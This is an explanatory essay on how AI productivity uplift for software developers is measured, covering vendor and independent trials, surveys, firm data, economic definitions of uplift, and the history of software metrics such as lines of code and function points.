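# Measuring how much AI helps software developers when vendors, developers and trials disagree

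## What AI uplift is and why the figures conflict

AI uplift in software work is the factor or percentage by which access to artificial intelligence (AI) changes what a developer, team or company achieves, compared with the same work without AI. Tools that write code reached the general market in mid-2022. Since then, their makers, their users, economists and AI safety researchers have tried to measure the gain. Their estimates differ on its size and, in one well-known case, on whether AI helps or hinders.

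Five estimates show the range. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, timed freelance programmers with and without GitHub Copilot; three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In 2026 METR also surveyed 349 technical workers about their own gains from AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on its own engineers in a June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*. Two Harvard economists, Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed the work records of 718 firms.

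| Kind of evidence | Source | Figure | Period | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early vendor trial | Peng and colleagues | About 56% less time | May–June 2022 | Time to write one small program |
| Independent trial | Becker and colleagues | 19% more time | February–June 2025 | Time to finish real tasks in large, mature projects |
| Survey | METR | 3x (median) | February–April 2026 | Workers' own estimates of their gain in speed |
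| Company statement | Anthropic | 8x | April–June 2026, against 2024 | Lines of code per engineer per day that joined the main code |
| Work records | Chen and Stratton | No significant rise | January 2021–March 2026 | Finished work items and projects per firm |

Some of the gap arises because some figures measure time and others measure speed. If AI removes a share *r* of the time a task takes, a developer gets through 1/(1 − *r*) times as much work per hour. The freelancers with Copilot averaged 71 minutes, against 161 without it, so they took 56% less time and worked 2.3 times as fast. By the same conversion, taking 19% more time means working at 0.84 times the speed. The first three figures, expressed as speeds, are 2.3, 0.84 and 3, so they still differ widely. The eightfold figure measures the amount of code produced, and more code does not necessarily mean more useful work.

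Some figures are also cited more often than others. *Vibe Coding*, a literature review from August 2026, calls the Copilot result the most repeated productivity number in the material reviewed, and notes that every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain. One of those studies was a trial inside Google, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), in which developers with AI were about 21% faster.

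### The comparison nobody can observe

An uplift figure compares what happened when a developer used AI with what would have happened without it. Researchers can't observe the second outcome, called the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it. Having the developer repeat the job without AI doesn't solve this, because people who have just solved a problem solve it faster the second time.

Each row of the table uses a different comparison to represent work without AI. Peng and colleagues used other freelancers, who wrote the same program without the tool. Becker and colleagues used other tasks by the same developers. METR's survey respondents imagined the comparison. Anthropic used its own past, so its figure includes the effects of whatever else changed at the company over two years. Chen and Stratton used firms that had not yet adopted the tools.

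If developers share a misconception about how long their work would have taken without AI, a larger sample makes their average estimate more precise but does not remove the error. In METR's early-2025 trial, for example, developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had lengthened it.

### One feature from request to release

Suppose the customers of a billing program want to download their invoices as a spreadsheet. Someone records the request as an *issue*, an entry in a tracking system such as Jira that describes a bug, a wanted feature or other work. If the request is part of a larger project, the team files the issue under an *epic*, the entry for the whole project. A developer takes the issue and finds out which invoices the customers mean. She then opens the *repository*, which holds the program's code and the history of changes to it. She writes the new code and saves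 it in steps called *commits*.

Once the download works on her own machine, she opens a *pull request*, a set of code changes that she submits for review before they join the main code. A colleague reads it and finds that the download crashes for customers who have no invoices yet. She fixes that. Automated tests check that the new code works and that the old features still do; she has probably been running them since her first draft. Someone then *merges* the pull request into the main code. Customers benefit only once the team releases the new version, or *deploys* it to production.

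AI does the most in the middle of this path, where the code gets written. It can also write tests, explain unfamiliar code, open the pull request and review it. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. The company looked back at earlier incidents on its claude.ai website and estimated that, if the reviewer had checked every change, it would have stopped about one in three of the bugs responsible. Its staff still set the goals, and it says human review has become a bottleneck.

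Suppose the download takes ten hours of work, four writing code and six on everything else. If AI halves the coding time, the job takes eight hours, and the developer works 1.25 times as fast. Even if AI made the coding instantaneous, the job would still take six hours, so faster coding can't make the developer more than 1.67 times as fast. When AI halves the coding time, a researcher who timed only the coding would report that speed doubled, while one who timed the whole job would report a 25% gain, and both would be right. If the colleague then takes longer to review the AI's code, as Chen and Stratton found for agents, the gain on the whole job shrinks.

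The studies in the table stopped measuring at different points on this path. The freelancers' time ran from when they received the starting files until their code passed twelve automated tests, with no colleague or release involved. Becker and colleagues included the hours developers spent on revisions after review. Anthropic counted lines of code at the merge, while Chen and Stratton counted issues and epics after deployment. The eightfold rise and the absence of a significant rise therefore come from different stages of the work as well as different companies.

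### Coding assistants and coding agents

A coding assistant suggests or explains code while a person writes it. The first widely sold one, GitHub Copilot, suggested lines and whole functions as developers typed, and they accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion. Peng and colleagues finished their experiment on 20 June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available.

A coding agent carries out a whole software task in many steps, with a person setting the task and checking the result. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, describe the mechanism as a loop around a language model:

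1. The agent's software sends the model a description of the task.
2. The model replies, usually with a request to use a tool: open a file, run a command, start the tests.
3. The software runs the tool, asking the user's permission first if the action is sensitive, and adds the result to the record of the session.
4. The software sends the longer record back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete.

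An agent given the invoice request would search the repository for the code that handles invoices, write the export, run the tests, fix any failures and perhaps open the pull request. The developer could do something else in the meantime.

Agents came into wide use in the first half of 2025. Anthropic released a research preview of its agent, Claude Code, that February. A year later, Robbes and colleagues estimated that between 22% and 29% of the 128,018 projects they sampled on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, had adopted an agent. They could detect this because agents leave traces, such as instruction files in the repository or a co-author's line in a commit, although users can switch some of these off. Code completion by an assistant leaves no such traces. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that at the company, where use is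 heavy, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked by August 2026.

The two older trials are not much of a guide to a team that hands an agent hours of work at a time. The Copilot trial tested an assistant from 2022. Becker's developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor that included an agent, but they worked with it interactively rather than leaving it to run alone. Agents also make time harder to measure. In its February report on a second trial, METR (2026) described developers who worked on an unrelated task while the agent ran and then struggled to say how long either job had taken.

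### How researchers estimate the missing half

When developers choose when to use AI, they tend to use it on tasks that suit it, and keen users differ from reluctant ones in other ways too. A randomised trial uses chance to decide which tasks or people may use AI, so that other differences average out. Becker's developers first listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided, for nearly every task, whether AI was allowed or forbidden. Peng and colleagues instead randomised people, assigning 45 to work with Copilot and 50 to work without it. Becker's trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, since developers could leave it switched off on tasks where it was allowed.

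One group can still get harder tasks by chance, particularly in a small trial. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. The interval ran from 21% to 89% for the Copilot trial, and from 2% longer to 39% longer for Becker's. Researchers call a result statistically significant when the interval excludes zero.

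A finding of "no significant rise" does not mean there was no rise, though people often read it that way. Chen and Stratton's interval for the change in finished work after firms adopted agents included zero and had an upper limit of 12%. Their data are therefore consistent with no gain or a modest one, but not with a large one. An interval also accounts only for chance variation, not for errors caused by a bad comparison or a badly worded question.

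Chen and Stratton could not randomly assign 718 firms to use agents, so they compared early and late adopters over time, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose a firm starts using agents in January and goes from 100 finished issues a month to 115 by June, while a firm still without agents goes from 100 to 110. The second firm's growth is used to estimate how much the first would have grown anyway, so the estimated effect is 5 issues a month instead of 15. This works only if the two firms would have grown equally without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that they would, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay some purchases far more than others for reasons that have little to do with growth. That is plausible, but less reliable than random assignment, since a firm might hurry its purchase because it is expanding. The method also averages in employees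 who never open the tool, which Chen and Stratton say is probably why their gains in code are on the low side compared with earlier work.

The last concept is the selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks measured differ from those left out. It affected METR's second trial, which began in August 2025. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand. The trial assigned tasks at random, but the tasks with the most to gain from AI were never submitted, so METR concluded that its estimate was probably too low. METR's survey may instead overstate the gains, because only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

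### Who needs the number

The useful figure for a company deciding whether to buy a tool is the change in finished work across everyone who would get access, minus the cost of licences and extra review. Even a small gain can be worth buying. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, a 2% rise in finished work pays for any tool that costs less than $4,000. A true effect well under Chen and Stratton's 12% ceiling could therefore justify the purchase, even though it is far smaller than a factor of eight. If pull requests are piling up unread, the company might do better to free up reviewers before paying for more licences.

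An economist asks what happens to output, prices and jobs across many firms. Peng and colleagues noted that Americans in computer and mathematical occupations earned $464.8 billion in 2021, roughly 2% of national output. Cutting that bill by the 55.8% they measured on writing a small web server would save about $259 billion, but only if the same saving applied to everything those 4.6 million people do. The economist also has to know whether the saved time leads to more software, cheaper software or fewer jobs. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in firms' total employment after the firms adopted agents, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%.

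Forecasters care about the rate of change, so they can use a measure that is wrong by a constant factor. METR's respondents estimated that AI increased the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026. They gave both answers in 2026, so the earlier one depends on memory. If they overstated both by the same proportion, the growth between the two is still right. A bias that changes from year to year distorts a forecast far more, and METR's trials became biased in this way when developers began to hold back tasks.

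The most demanding user of uplift figures is an evaluator checking an AI developer's safety threshold, a level of capability or acceleration at which the company has promised to reassess its risks or strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has such a threshold, which concerns AI doubling the rate of AI progress. That rate depends on researchers' judgement and on computing power for experiments as well as on code. Kwa (2026), written by a METR researcher in a personal capacity, shows how much the result depends on which quantity is measured. If researchers who used to spend half their time coding now produce eight times as much code, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model puts each researcher's total output at the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times the old level. When computing power is included as a second input, the overall pace of research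 rises by a factor of about 1.8, just short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. The estimate would be lower if AI's code is wordier, and higher if AI also helps with tasks other than coding.

Mistakes are also more serious for the evaluator. A buyer who overestimates uplift wastes licence fees, while an evaluator who underestimates it may let a company cross its threshold unnoticed. The buyer should therefore look at the bottom of the interval and the evaluator at the top. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the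 early-warning threshold.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. To apply the threshold, an evaluator must also work out how much of that change AI caused. Outsiders can hardly repeat the exercise because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

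## Time saved and value gained: three definitions of uplift

When AI speeds up some kinds of work more than others, people change what they work on. An engineer may write more code and fewer documents, or build small tools that she wouldn't have bothered to build by hand. Anyone who wants to time her with and without AI must then decide whether to time the tasks she used to do or the ones she does now. In a May 2026 note for METR, the economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill separated three quantities that people call uplift.

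- *Uplift on old tasks* takes the tasks of a typical day before AI. It is the time they took without AI divided by the time they take with it.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the tasks of a typical day once AI is available, including any that she still does by hand.
- *Uplift in value* is the worth of what a person produces with AI divided by the worth of what she produced in the same hours without it, when she is free to choose her tasks in both cases. Worth can mean revenue, finished papers or whatever else the work is for.

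Under some simplifying assumptions, the three always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

### A day of documents and pull requests

METR's example is an engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents and pull requests. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't make writing documents any faster.

| Task | Hours each, without AI | Number per day, without AI | Hours each, with AI | Number per day, with AI |
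|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Pull request | 1 | 4 | ½ | 8 |

Her old tasks took eight hours and now take 4 + 2 = 6, so uplift on them is 8/6 − 1, or 33%. Her new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take 4 + 8 = 12 without it, so uplift on them is 12/8 − 1, or 50%.

Calculating the value gained requires a value function, which is a rule for how much a given mix of documents and pull requests is worth. METR's economists used the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. With this function, each kind of work makes the other more useful, and a day of pull requests with no documents is worth nothing. If the developer spends *h* hours on documents, her day is worth √(*h* × (8 − *h*)) without AI and √(*h* × 2(8 − *h*)) with it. Both are largest at *h* = 4, so she splits her day evenly either way. The value of her day rises from √(4 × 4)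 = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%.

If she had AI but kept to her old proportions, she could finish 5⅓ documents and 5⅓ pull requests in eight hours. That output would be worth 5.33, which is 33% more than before. Her gain of 41% has to be larger because she writes more of whatever AI has made faster to produce.

The new-task figure of 50% overstates her 41% gain because it assumes that, without AI, she would do by hand a list of tasks that she would only choose with AI. Repeating her new day without AI would take 12 hours, or 1.5 times eight. But she would then have no reason to write twice as many pull requests as documents. She could produce the same value of 5.66 by writing 5.66 of each, which would take 11.3 hours, or 1.41 times eight.

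The three definitions give similar results here because the speed-up is small. Suppose instead that a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. If the developer splits her day evenly between documents and pull requests, she used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a pull request, and she now finishes four of each. Her old tasks would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, an uplift of 67%. Her new tasks would take 24 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 200%. The value of her work rises from √3.2 ≈ 1.79 to 4, an uplift of 124%. She could honestly report that AI had made her 1.7 times or three times as productive, depending on which set of tasks she used.

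### The same problem in the cost of living

Economists have dealt with this same ordering for a century in measuring inflation. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) recounts that in 1924 the Russian economist Konüs defined the true change in the cost of living as the lowest cost of reaching a given standard of living at today's prices, divided by the lowest cost of reaching it at yesterday's. Nobody can observe this ratio directly, but a statistician can price yesterday's shopping basket at both sets of prices. The result, the Laspeyres index, overstates the true change because households buy less of what has become relatively expensive. Pricing today's basket instead gives the Paasche index, which understates the true change.

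For the engineer, hours take the place of money, and the time a task takes is its price. With pull requests twice as fast, her old basket of tasks takes 6/8 = 0.75 of the time it did, and her new basket takes 8/12 = 0.67. The true figure is 0.71. Uplift is one divided by each of these figures, so the old basket, which overstates the time needed, gives the lowest uplift at 1.33. The new basket gives the highest at 1.5, and the true uplift is 1.41.

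When the two indexes are not too far apart, Diewert suggests approximating the true index by the square root of their product. For the engineer this gives √(1.33 × 1.5) = 1.41, the same as the value figure. The match is exact only because documents and pull requests count equally in her value function.

### The time-share formula

Uplift on old tasks needs only two numbers. If a share *p* of a person's time without AI goes to tasks that AI makes *s* times as fast, and the mix of tasks stays fixed, each hour of old work shrinks to (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* hours. Then:

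uplift = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If the engineer spends half her time on pull requests and does them five times faster, her overall speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.1) = 1.67, the 67% found above. Doing them ten times faster gives 1.82, and a hundred times faster gives 1.98. No speed-up on pull requests can raise this above 2, because the documents still take half of her old day. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − *p*), which gave the 1.67 limit for the invoice download.

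Uplift on new tasks has no such ceiling. If *q* is the share of time a person with AI spends on those tasks, the formula becomes (1 − *q*) + *q* × *s*, which grows without limit as *s* does. METR's survey report (2026) gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week making a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That comes to 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 times the old speed. If the academic made no websites before, uplift on old tasks is zero.

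*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) calculates how much a person's output grows when AI speeds up 10% of their work time fivefold. The answer depends on whether the 10% is measured before or after AI is introduced, and people can easily put a share measured after into a formula meant for one measured before. It also depends on how well the faster tasks can replace the others. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when people switch more readily to the tasks that have become faster.

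| How well the tasks replace each other | Gain if the 10% is from before AI | Gain if the 10% is from after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all: fixed proportions (elasticity 0) | 8.7% | 40% |
| Poorly (½) | 12% | 26.2% |
| Enough to keep time shares constant (1) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Well (2) | 40% | 8.7% |
| Perfectly | 400% | Impossible |

The 8.7% in the top row comes from the time-share formula and is the least a sensible person could gain. She would gain the most by dropping everything else and working five times as fast all day, but then she could not be spending only 10% of her time on those tasks. The 8.7% in the right-hand column has a different cause. If the tasks can substitute well for each other and she still spends only a tenth of her day on the faster ones, she can have spent only about 2% of it on them before, so there was little to gain.

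### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham guessed that AI mostly helps with things people would not otherwise do. He gave the example of spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would take him eight hours without it. On paper, he does 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. He compared the effect of AI to selling a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota, rather than making all cars cheaper. The buyer gets a much more expensive car but gains less than the full difference in price, because she was never willing to pay it.

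METR's economists call a task a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick, and if it adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. In *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical companion to the note, one of them describes how he began building apps for personal use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Earlier tools had also reduced the work, but not enough to make it worth the effort. Months of work now took minutes, but he had written almost no personal software before, which is evidence that he did not value it very highly. When the amount of a task people do rises from near zero to a large quantity, uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any factor.

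Cadillac tasks still have some value, and a person's choices put limits on how much. Suppose a task takes a researcher one hour with AI and would take her 25 by hand. If she does it with AI, she must think it is worth at least an hour of her other work, but presumably less than 25 hours if she never did it by hand. Kwa used the lower limit to argue that even barely useful code is worth at least 4% as much, per hour it would take by hand, as the ordinary code a researcher would write by hand. His examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

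These limits are wide, and narrowing them requires finding out how much a person would want the task done if it took an intermediate amount of time. Cunningham proposed adding an artificial delay to each task, such as five minutes of filling in CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to block bots), and watching which tasks people drop. Asking people directly is easier. In a survey, METR asked about value and speed separately, and the median answers were 1.4x to 2x for value and 3x for speed.

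Trials also have to choose a list of tasks. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, AI did not seem to be changing which tasks developers did, so time saved was probably a fair guide to value gained. In the second trial (METR, 2026), developers were most likely to hold back Cadillac tasks, which pushes the estimate towards uplift on old tasks.

### What the ordering assumes about people

Uplift in value is at least as large as uplift on old tasks if the engineer chooses her mix of tasks well once she has AI, since she could always have kept her old mix. It is no larger than uplift on new tasks if she chose her mix well before she had AI. If she chose badly at only one of these points, one half of the ordering can fail while the other still holds.

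People can only choose well if they know how much AI speeds them up. Suppose AI makes each pull request take 20% longer, but the engineer believes it takes 20% less time, which is roughly the mistake made by the developers Becker studied. Her old tasks would now take 8.8 hours instead of eight, a loss of 9%. Because of her mistake, she moves two hours from documents to pull requests and finishes two documents and five pull requests. That work would have taken her seven hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 7/8, a loss of 12.5%, which is worse than the loss on old tasks. Her choices before AI were sound, so the new-task figure is still an upper limit on uplift in value, and she has lost at least 12.5% of the value she used to produce.

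She may also know the speed-up but want something other than value. Kwa suggests that researchers may write extra code because "vibe coding is fun", and convenience or company policy can have the same effect. If pull requests really are twice as fast, and she enjoys them so much that she writes fourteen a day and only one document, uplift is 88% on new tasks and still 33% on old tasks, but the value of her day falls by 6%, from 4 to √14 ≈ 3.74. The upper limit can also fail if she was choosing badly before. An engineer who used to write seven pull requests and one document a day out of habit, and who switches to eight and four once she has AI, raises the value of her day by 114%, although uplift on her new tasks is only 50%.

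The argument also assumes that she can do any fraction of a task. If AI cuts a pull request from 60 minutes to 50, her old day's work takes 40 minutes less, an uplift of 9%. If 40 minutes is too short to finish anything else, she produces what she did before and uplift in value is zero. Indivisible tasks can also raise uplift in value above the upper limit. Suppose a company can move its database only during an eight-hour shutdown, and AI cuts the job from nine hours to eight. Uplift on that task is 12.5%, but the move may be worth several times as much as anything else she could have done that day.

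A related difficulty is deciding what counts as one task. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found people using Claude for around 11% of the tasks in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation involves, weighted by wages, and estimated that it made those tasks five times as fast. METR's economists think the result is more likely too high than too low, even though the task list predates AI, which could bias the result downward. They argue that one O\*NET entry covers many different pieces of work and people bring Claude the ones it does fastest. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, found this unconvincing, because chatbots can translate a text or write a memo from start to finish and the O\*NET entries are already narrow. But METR's argument could hold even if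 Claude does the whole job, because the paragraphs people now paste into a chatbot for translation may differ from those translators worked on in 2021.

### Toby Ord's objection

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord criticised the METR economists' assumptions about value functions. Windfall Trust reported that the economists acknowledged the assumptions were simplifications but replied that their main point holds under broader ones.

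The main theorem in *Formal Uplift* assumes that doubling every output doubles its value. The square-root function meets this condition, but many plausible functions don't. If the engineer's day were worth the number of documents times the number of pull requests, without the square root, her gain in the first example would be 100%, well outside the range of 33% to 50%. This particular problem is easy to fix by asking how many hours she would need without AI to match the value of her day with AI. The answer is 11.3 hours under either function, so the uplift is 41% again.

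A backlog that runs out is harder to deal with. Suppose only eight pull requests a day are worth writing, each worth slightly more than a document. Without AI she spends all eight hours on them. With AI she finishes them in four and writes four documents. Uplift on old tasks is 8/4, or 100%, and uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 50%. The order has reversed, although she made no mistake. This can happen because, in general, each index limits the true figure only at its own standard of living, as Diewert's chapter explains. The engineer can match her old output in half the time, while her new output would take one and a half times as long without AI, so there is no single uplift in value for the other two measures to bound.

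Cunningham and Whitfill also proved a version of the ordering that uses hours saved instead of ratios. It requires some activity, such as leisure, in which an extra hour is always worth the same. For the engineer with the backlog, that activity is work on documents. She saves four hours measured on her old tasks and four measured on her new ones, and she gains four documents at an hour each. All three measures are equal, so the ordering holds.

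For the general case, suppose the engineer in the first example can also go home early, but still spends four hours on pull requests as the time each one takes falls from an hour to thirty minutes, one minute at a time. She saves the first minute on each of four pull requests and the last minute on each of nearly eight. Multiplying the full thirty minutes by four gives two hours saved, and multiplying it by eight gives four. Adding up the savings minute by minute, as the number of pull requests rises, gives the true gain of about 2.8 hours.

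## How software output has been measured since the 1960s

Measuring uplift, however it is defined, requires measuring how much work got done. Software has no unit of output comparable to a tonne of steel. One reason, given by Brooks (1986) in *No Silver Bullet*, is that no two parts of a program are alike, because programmers who notice two similar parts turn them into one and use it twice. Counting parts therefore means counting unlike things. Counting copies doesn't help either, since nearly all the cost of software lies in developing it. Engineers and managers have proposed substitute measures since the 1960s, and studies of AI still use many of them.

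### Lines of code

The oldest substitute is the line of code. According to *History of software metrics as a subject area*, companies in the late 1960s routinely used lines per programmer-month to measure productivity and defects per thousand lines to measure quality. Connolley (1990), in *An Empirical Study of Function Points Analysis Reliability*, cites a list of eleven ways to count lines, which differ, for instance, on whether to include comments.

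The more serious problem appears when one program does the same job as another in fewer lines. Suppose two teams build the same control system. One works in assembly language, where the programmer writes out nearly every instruction to the processor, and the other in C, where one line can stand for several instructions. Sommerville (2008), in *Cross-language productivity comparisons*, gives these figures:

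| | Assembly | C |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Coding and testing | 18 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Analysis, design and documentation | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Total time | 28 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Lines per month | 714 | 300 |

The C team finishes eight weeks earlier but appears less than half as productive, partly because it writes fewer lines of code while spending the same ten weeks on analysis, design and documentation as the other team.

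*Software Quality Metrics* (Jones, 2012) reports a more extreme case from a consulting study of one telephone switching system in ten languages. The assembly version took 782 months of work, and the version in Smalltalk, a much more concise language, took 195. Assembly scored 480 lines per month and Smalltalk 162, so the version that needed a quarter of the effort looked a third as productive. The company's developers wanted to adopt newer languages, but their managers resisted because the company's own line counts made the old ones look more productive.

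Line counts distort defect rates in the same way. In another of Jones's examples, a C program of 2,000 lines has 65 defects and the equivalent Java program of 1,000 lines has 50. The Java program has fewer defects but a higher defect rate, at 50 per thousand lines against 32.5. Jones calls the use of line counts in economic studies "professional malpractice", though he accepts them for measuring coding speed.

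Counting lines of code made programmers who used concise languages look slow, but it can make developers who use AI look fast, because the tool may write more code than a person would for the same job. If Claude's code is wordier than that of Anthropic's engineers, that accounts for some of the company's eightfold rise in lines per engineer.

### Function points

In 1979 Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed measuring what a program does for its users, however much code that takes. His unit, the function point, is the result of a four-step count, which Connolley sets out:

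1. The counter lists everything of five types that the user can recognise: inputs, outputs, inquiries, files the program maintains and files it reads from other programs. She rates each one low, average or high in complexity, depending on how many data fields and files it involves.
2. She gives each item a weight between 3 and 15, set by its type and complexity, and totals each type.
3. She adds the five totals together.
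4. She scores the whole program from 0 to 5 on each of 14 characteristics, such as transaction rate and ease of installation. A hundredth of the total score, plus 0.65, gives a multiplier between 0.65 and 1.35.

If the spreadsheet in the first section's invoice download has five fields drawn from two files, the download is an average output, worth 5 points. A small billing program with this download might also have two average inputs at 4 points each, one average inquiry at 4 and one average file at 10, for a total of 27 points. If the scores for the 14 characteristics add up to 30, the multiplier is 0.95 and the program measures 25.65 function points, regardless of its programming language.

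That removes Jones's paradox. His Smalltalk version now correctly scores higher, at 7.7 function points per month of work against 1.9 for the assembly version. The example is slightly awkward because Connolley describes the method as meant for business information systems, and a telephone switch works in real time. *Measuring Application Development and Maintenance*, a guideline Albrecht drafted for IBM in 1983, gives two further reasons for the measure. A customer with no technical training can check the count, and a team can make it as soon as the external design is complete, in time to estimate the cost. By 1983, seventeen IBM sites had measured 191 projects, which produced 137,000 function points in 830 years of work, or about 165 per person per year.

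Evidence is mixed on whether function points track effort better than lines of code do. In a study of 24 IBM applications that Connolley summarises, the two measures predicted working hours about equally well. In 1987, Kemerer tested four estimating models on 15 projects. Models based on lines of code missed the true effort by roughly 580% to 770% on average, and models based on functions by 85% to 103%. But much of the line-based models' error must have been one of scale, because after rescaling, the predictions of one of them explained 88% of the variation in effort, against 55% for function points. A company that always uses the same programming language and calibrates on its own projects may lose little by counting lines.

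Function points also depend on the judgement of the person counting. Connolley collected several claims about how far counters disagree. One textbook put the error at 10% for existing systems and 15–20% for planned ones, without describing its source. In an exercise in the early 1980s, about 20 people counted from the same requirements document, and their counts fell within 30% of the average. Connolley ran his own study with the method's users' association to try to settle the question. In 1993 his supervisor, Kemerer, published an analysis that put the average difference between two counters at just over 10%. The problem persists, and de Freitas, Fantinato and colleagues, in *Improving Reproducibility whilst Maintaining Accuracy in Function Point Analysis*, criticise earlier remedies for making counts more consistent by oversimplifying the rules.

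A 10% disagreement between counters is about as large as the largest gain from agents that is consistent with Chen and Stratton's data. Random disagreements average out over many projects, but the errors would not be random if the counters knew which teams had AI and expected those teams to deliver more. Function points also leave out anything the user cannot see, so a developer who spends a month making the billing program faster, safer or easier to change adds almost nothing to the count.

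### How much programmers differ

Even with a perfect unit of output, researchers would still face the problem that some programmers produce far more than others. The best-known evidence comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), in which Sackman, Erikson and Grant tested whether programmers found bugs faster at a terminal connected to the computer than by handing in jobs and waiting two hours for the results. Twelve professionals, with an average of seven years' experience, each debugged one program under each condition. The terminal was faster, but people remembered the table of individual differences, in which the slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug one of the programs and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

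Lampson (1967) had already criticized an earlier report of the experiment for failing to consider what its numbers meant. In *Programmer Variability* (1981), Dickey went back to the raw data and found that the 170 hours belonged to someone working in machine language with the two-hour waits, and the 6 hours to someone using a high-level language at a terminal. After he allowed for such differences, the programmers themselves differed by only 5 to 1. He also traced how the larger figure spread from a remark at a 1968 NATO conference to the trade press and then to textbooks.

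Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, corrected the ratio less drastically, to 14 to 1 within a single working condition and 9.5 to 1 without the assembly programmers. He mainly objected that a ratio of worst to best grows with the number of people tested, because a larger group is more likely to include someone even slower. He proposed comparing the typical member of the slower half with the typical member of the faster half. In data from 61 tasks and 614 people, that ratio was usually about 2 to 1. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) applies the same idea to programmers who all solved the same problem in Java. The slowest took 17 times as long as the fastest, but the programmer at the 75th percentile of completion time took only 2.55 times as long as the one at the 25th.

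A spread of 2 to 1 is still large compared with what most tools achieve. Prechelt found that the standard deviation of working times, a measure of their spread, was typically half the mean. After he corrected for chance, the median difference between two methods in the experiments he collected was 14%. For a trial that gives AI to one group and withholds it from another, a standard approximation says how many people each group needs:

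*n* ≈ 16 × (*s* / *d*)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation and *d* the true difference between the groups, both as shares of the mean. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With *s* at one half:

| True difference in time | Developers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 |
| 20% | 100 |
| 14% | about 200 |
| 10% | 400 |
| 5% | 1,600 |

The Copilot trial by Peng and colleagues had 45 and 50 people in its two groups. If its freelancers varied as much as Prechelt's programmers, it could reliably detect differences of about 30% or more. That was enough to detect the 56% difference it found, but the trial would often have missed an effect of typical size. The groups in Prechelt's collection were smaller, averaging eleven people.

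Small trials also exaggerate the effects they do find. With 16 developers in each group, a difference has to be at least about 35% to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 14%, every significant result in the right direction will be at least two and a half times the true size. Researchers can avoid much of this by comparing each developer's performance under different conditions, as Sackman's team did and as Becker's did by randomising tasks, but they then have to deal with differences between tasks.

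### Brooks's case against a tenfold gain

In 1986, Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, claimed that no single development in technology or management would make software work ten times as productive within a decade.

1. Software work consists of essential and accidental tasks. The essential ones are specifying, designing and testing a structure of interlocking concepts. The accidental ones are expressing that structure in a programming language and fitting it to a machine.
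2. The great advances of the past removed accidental difficulties. High-level languages, which most observers credited with at least a fivefold gain, freed programmers from thinking about registers and bits. Time-sharing, the terminal access that Sackman tested, spared them the wait for results.
3. The essential difficulties belong to software itself. Programs are complex, they must conform to arbitrary human institutions, people keep changing them, and nobody can draw them in one picture. Better means of expression do not touch any of this.
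4. Accidental tasks no longer take up more than nine-tenths of the effort.

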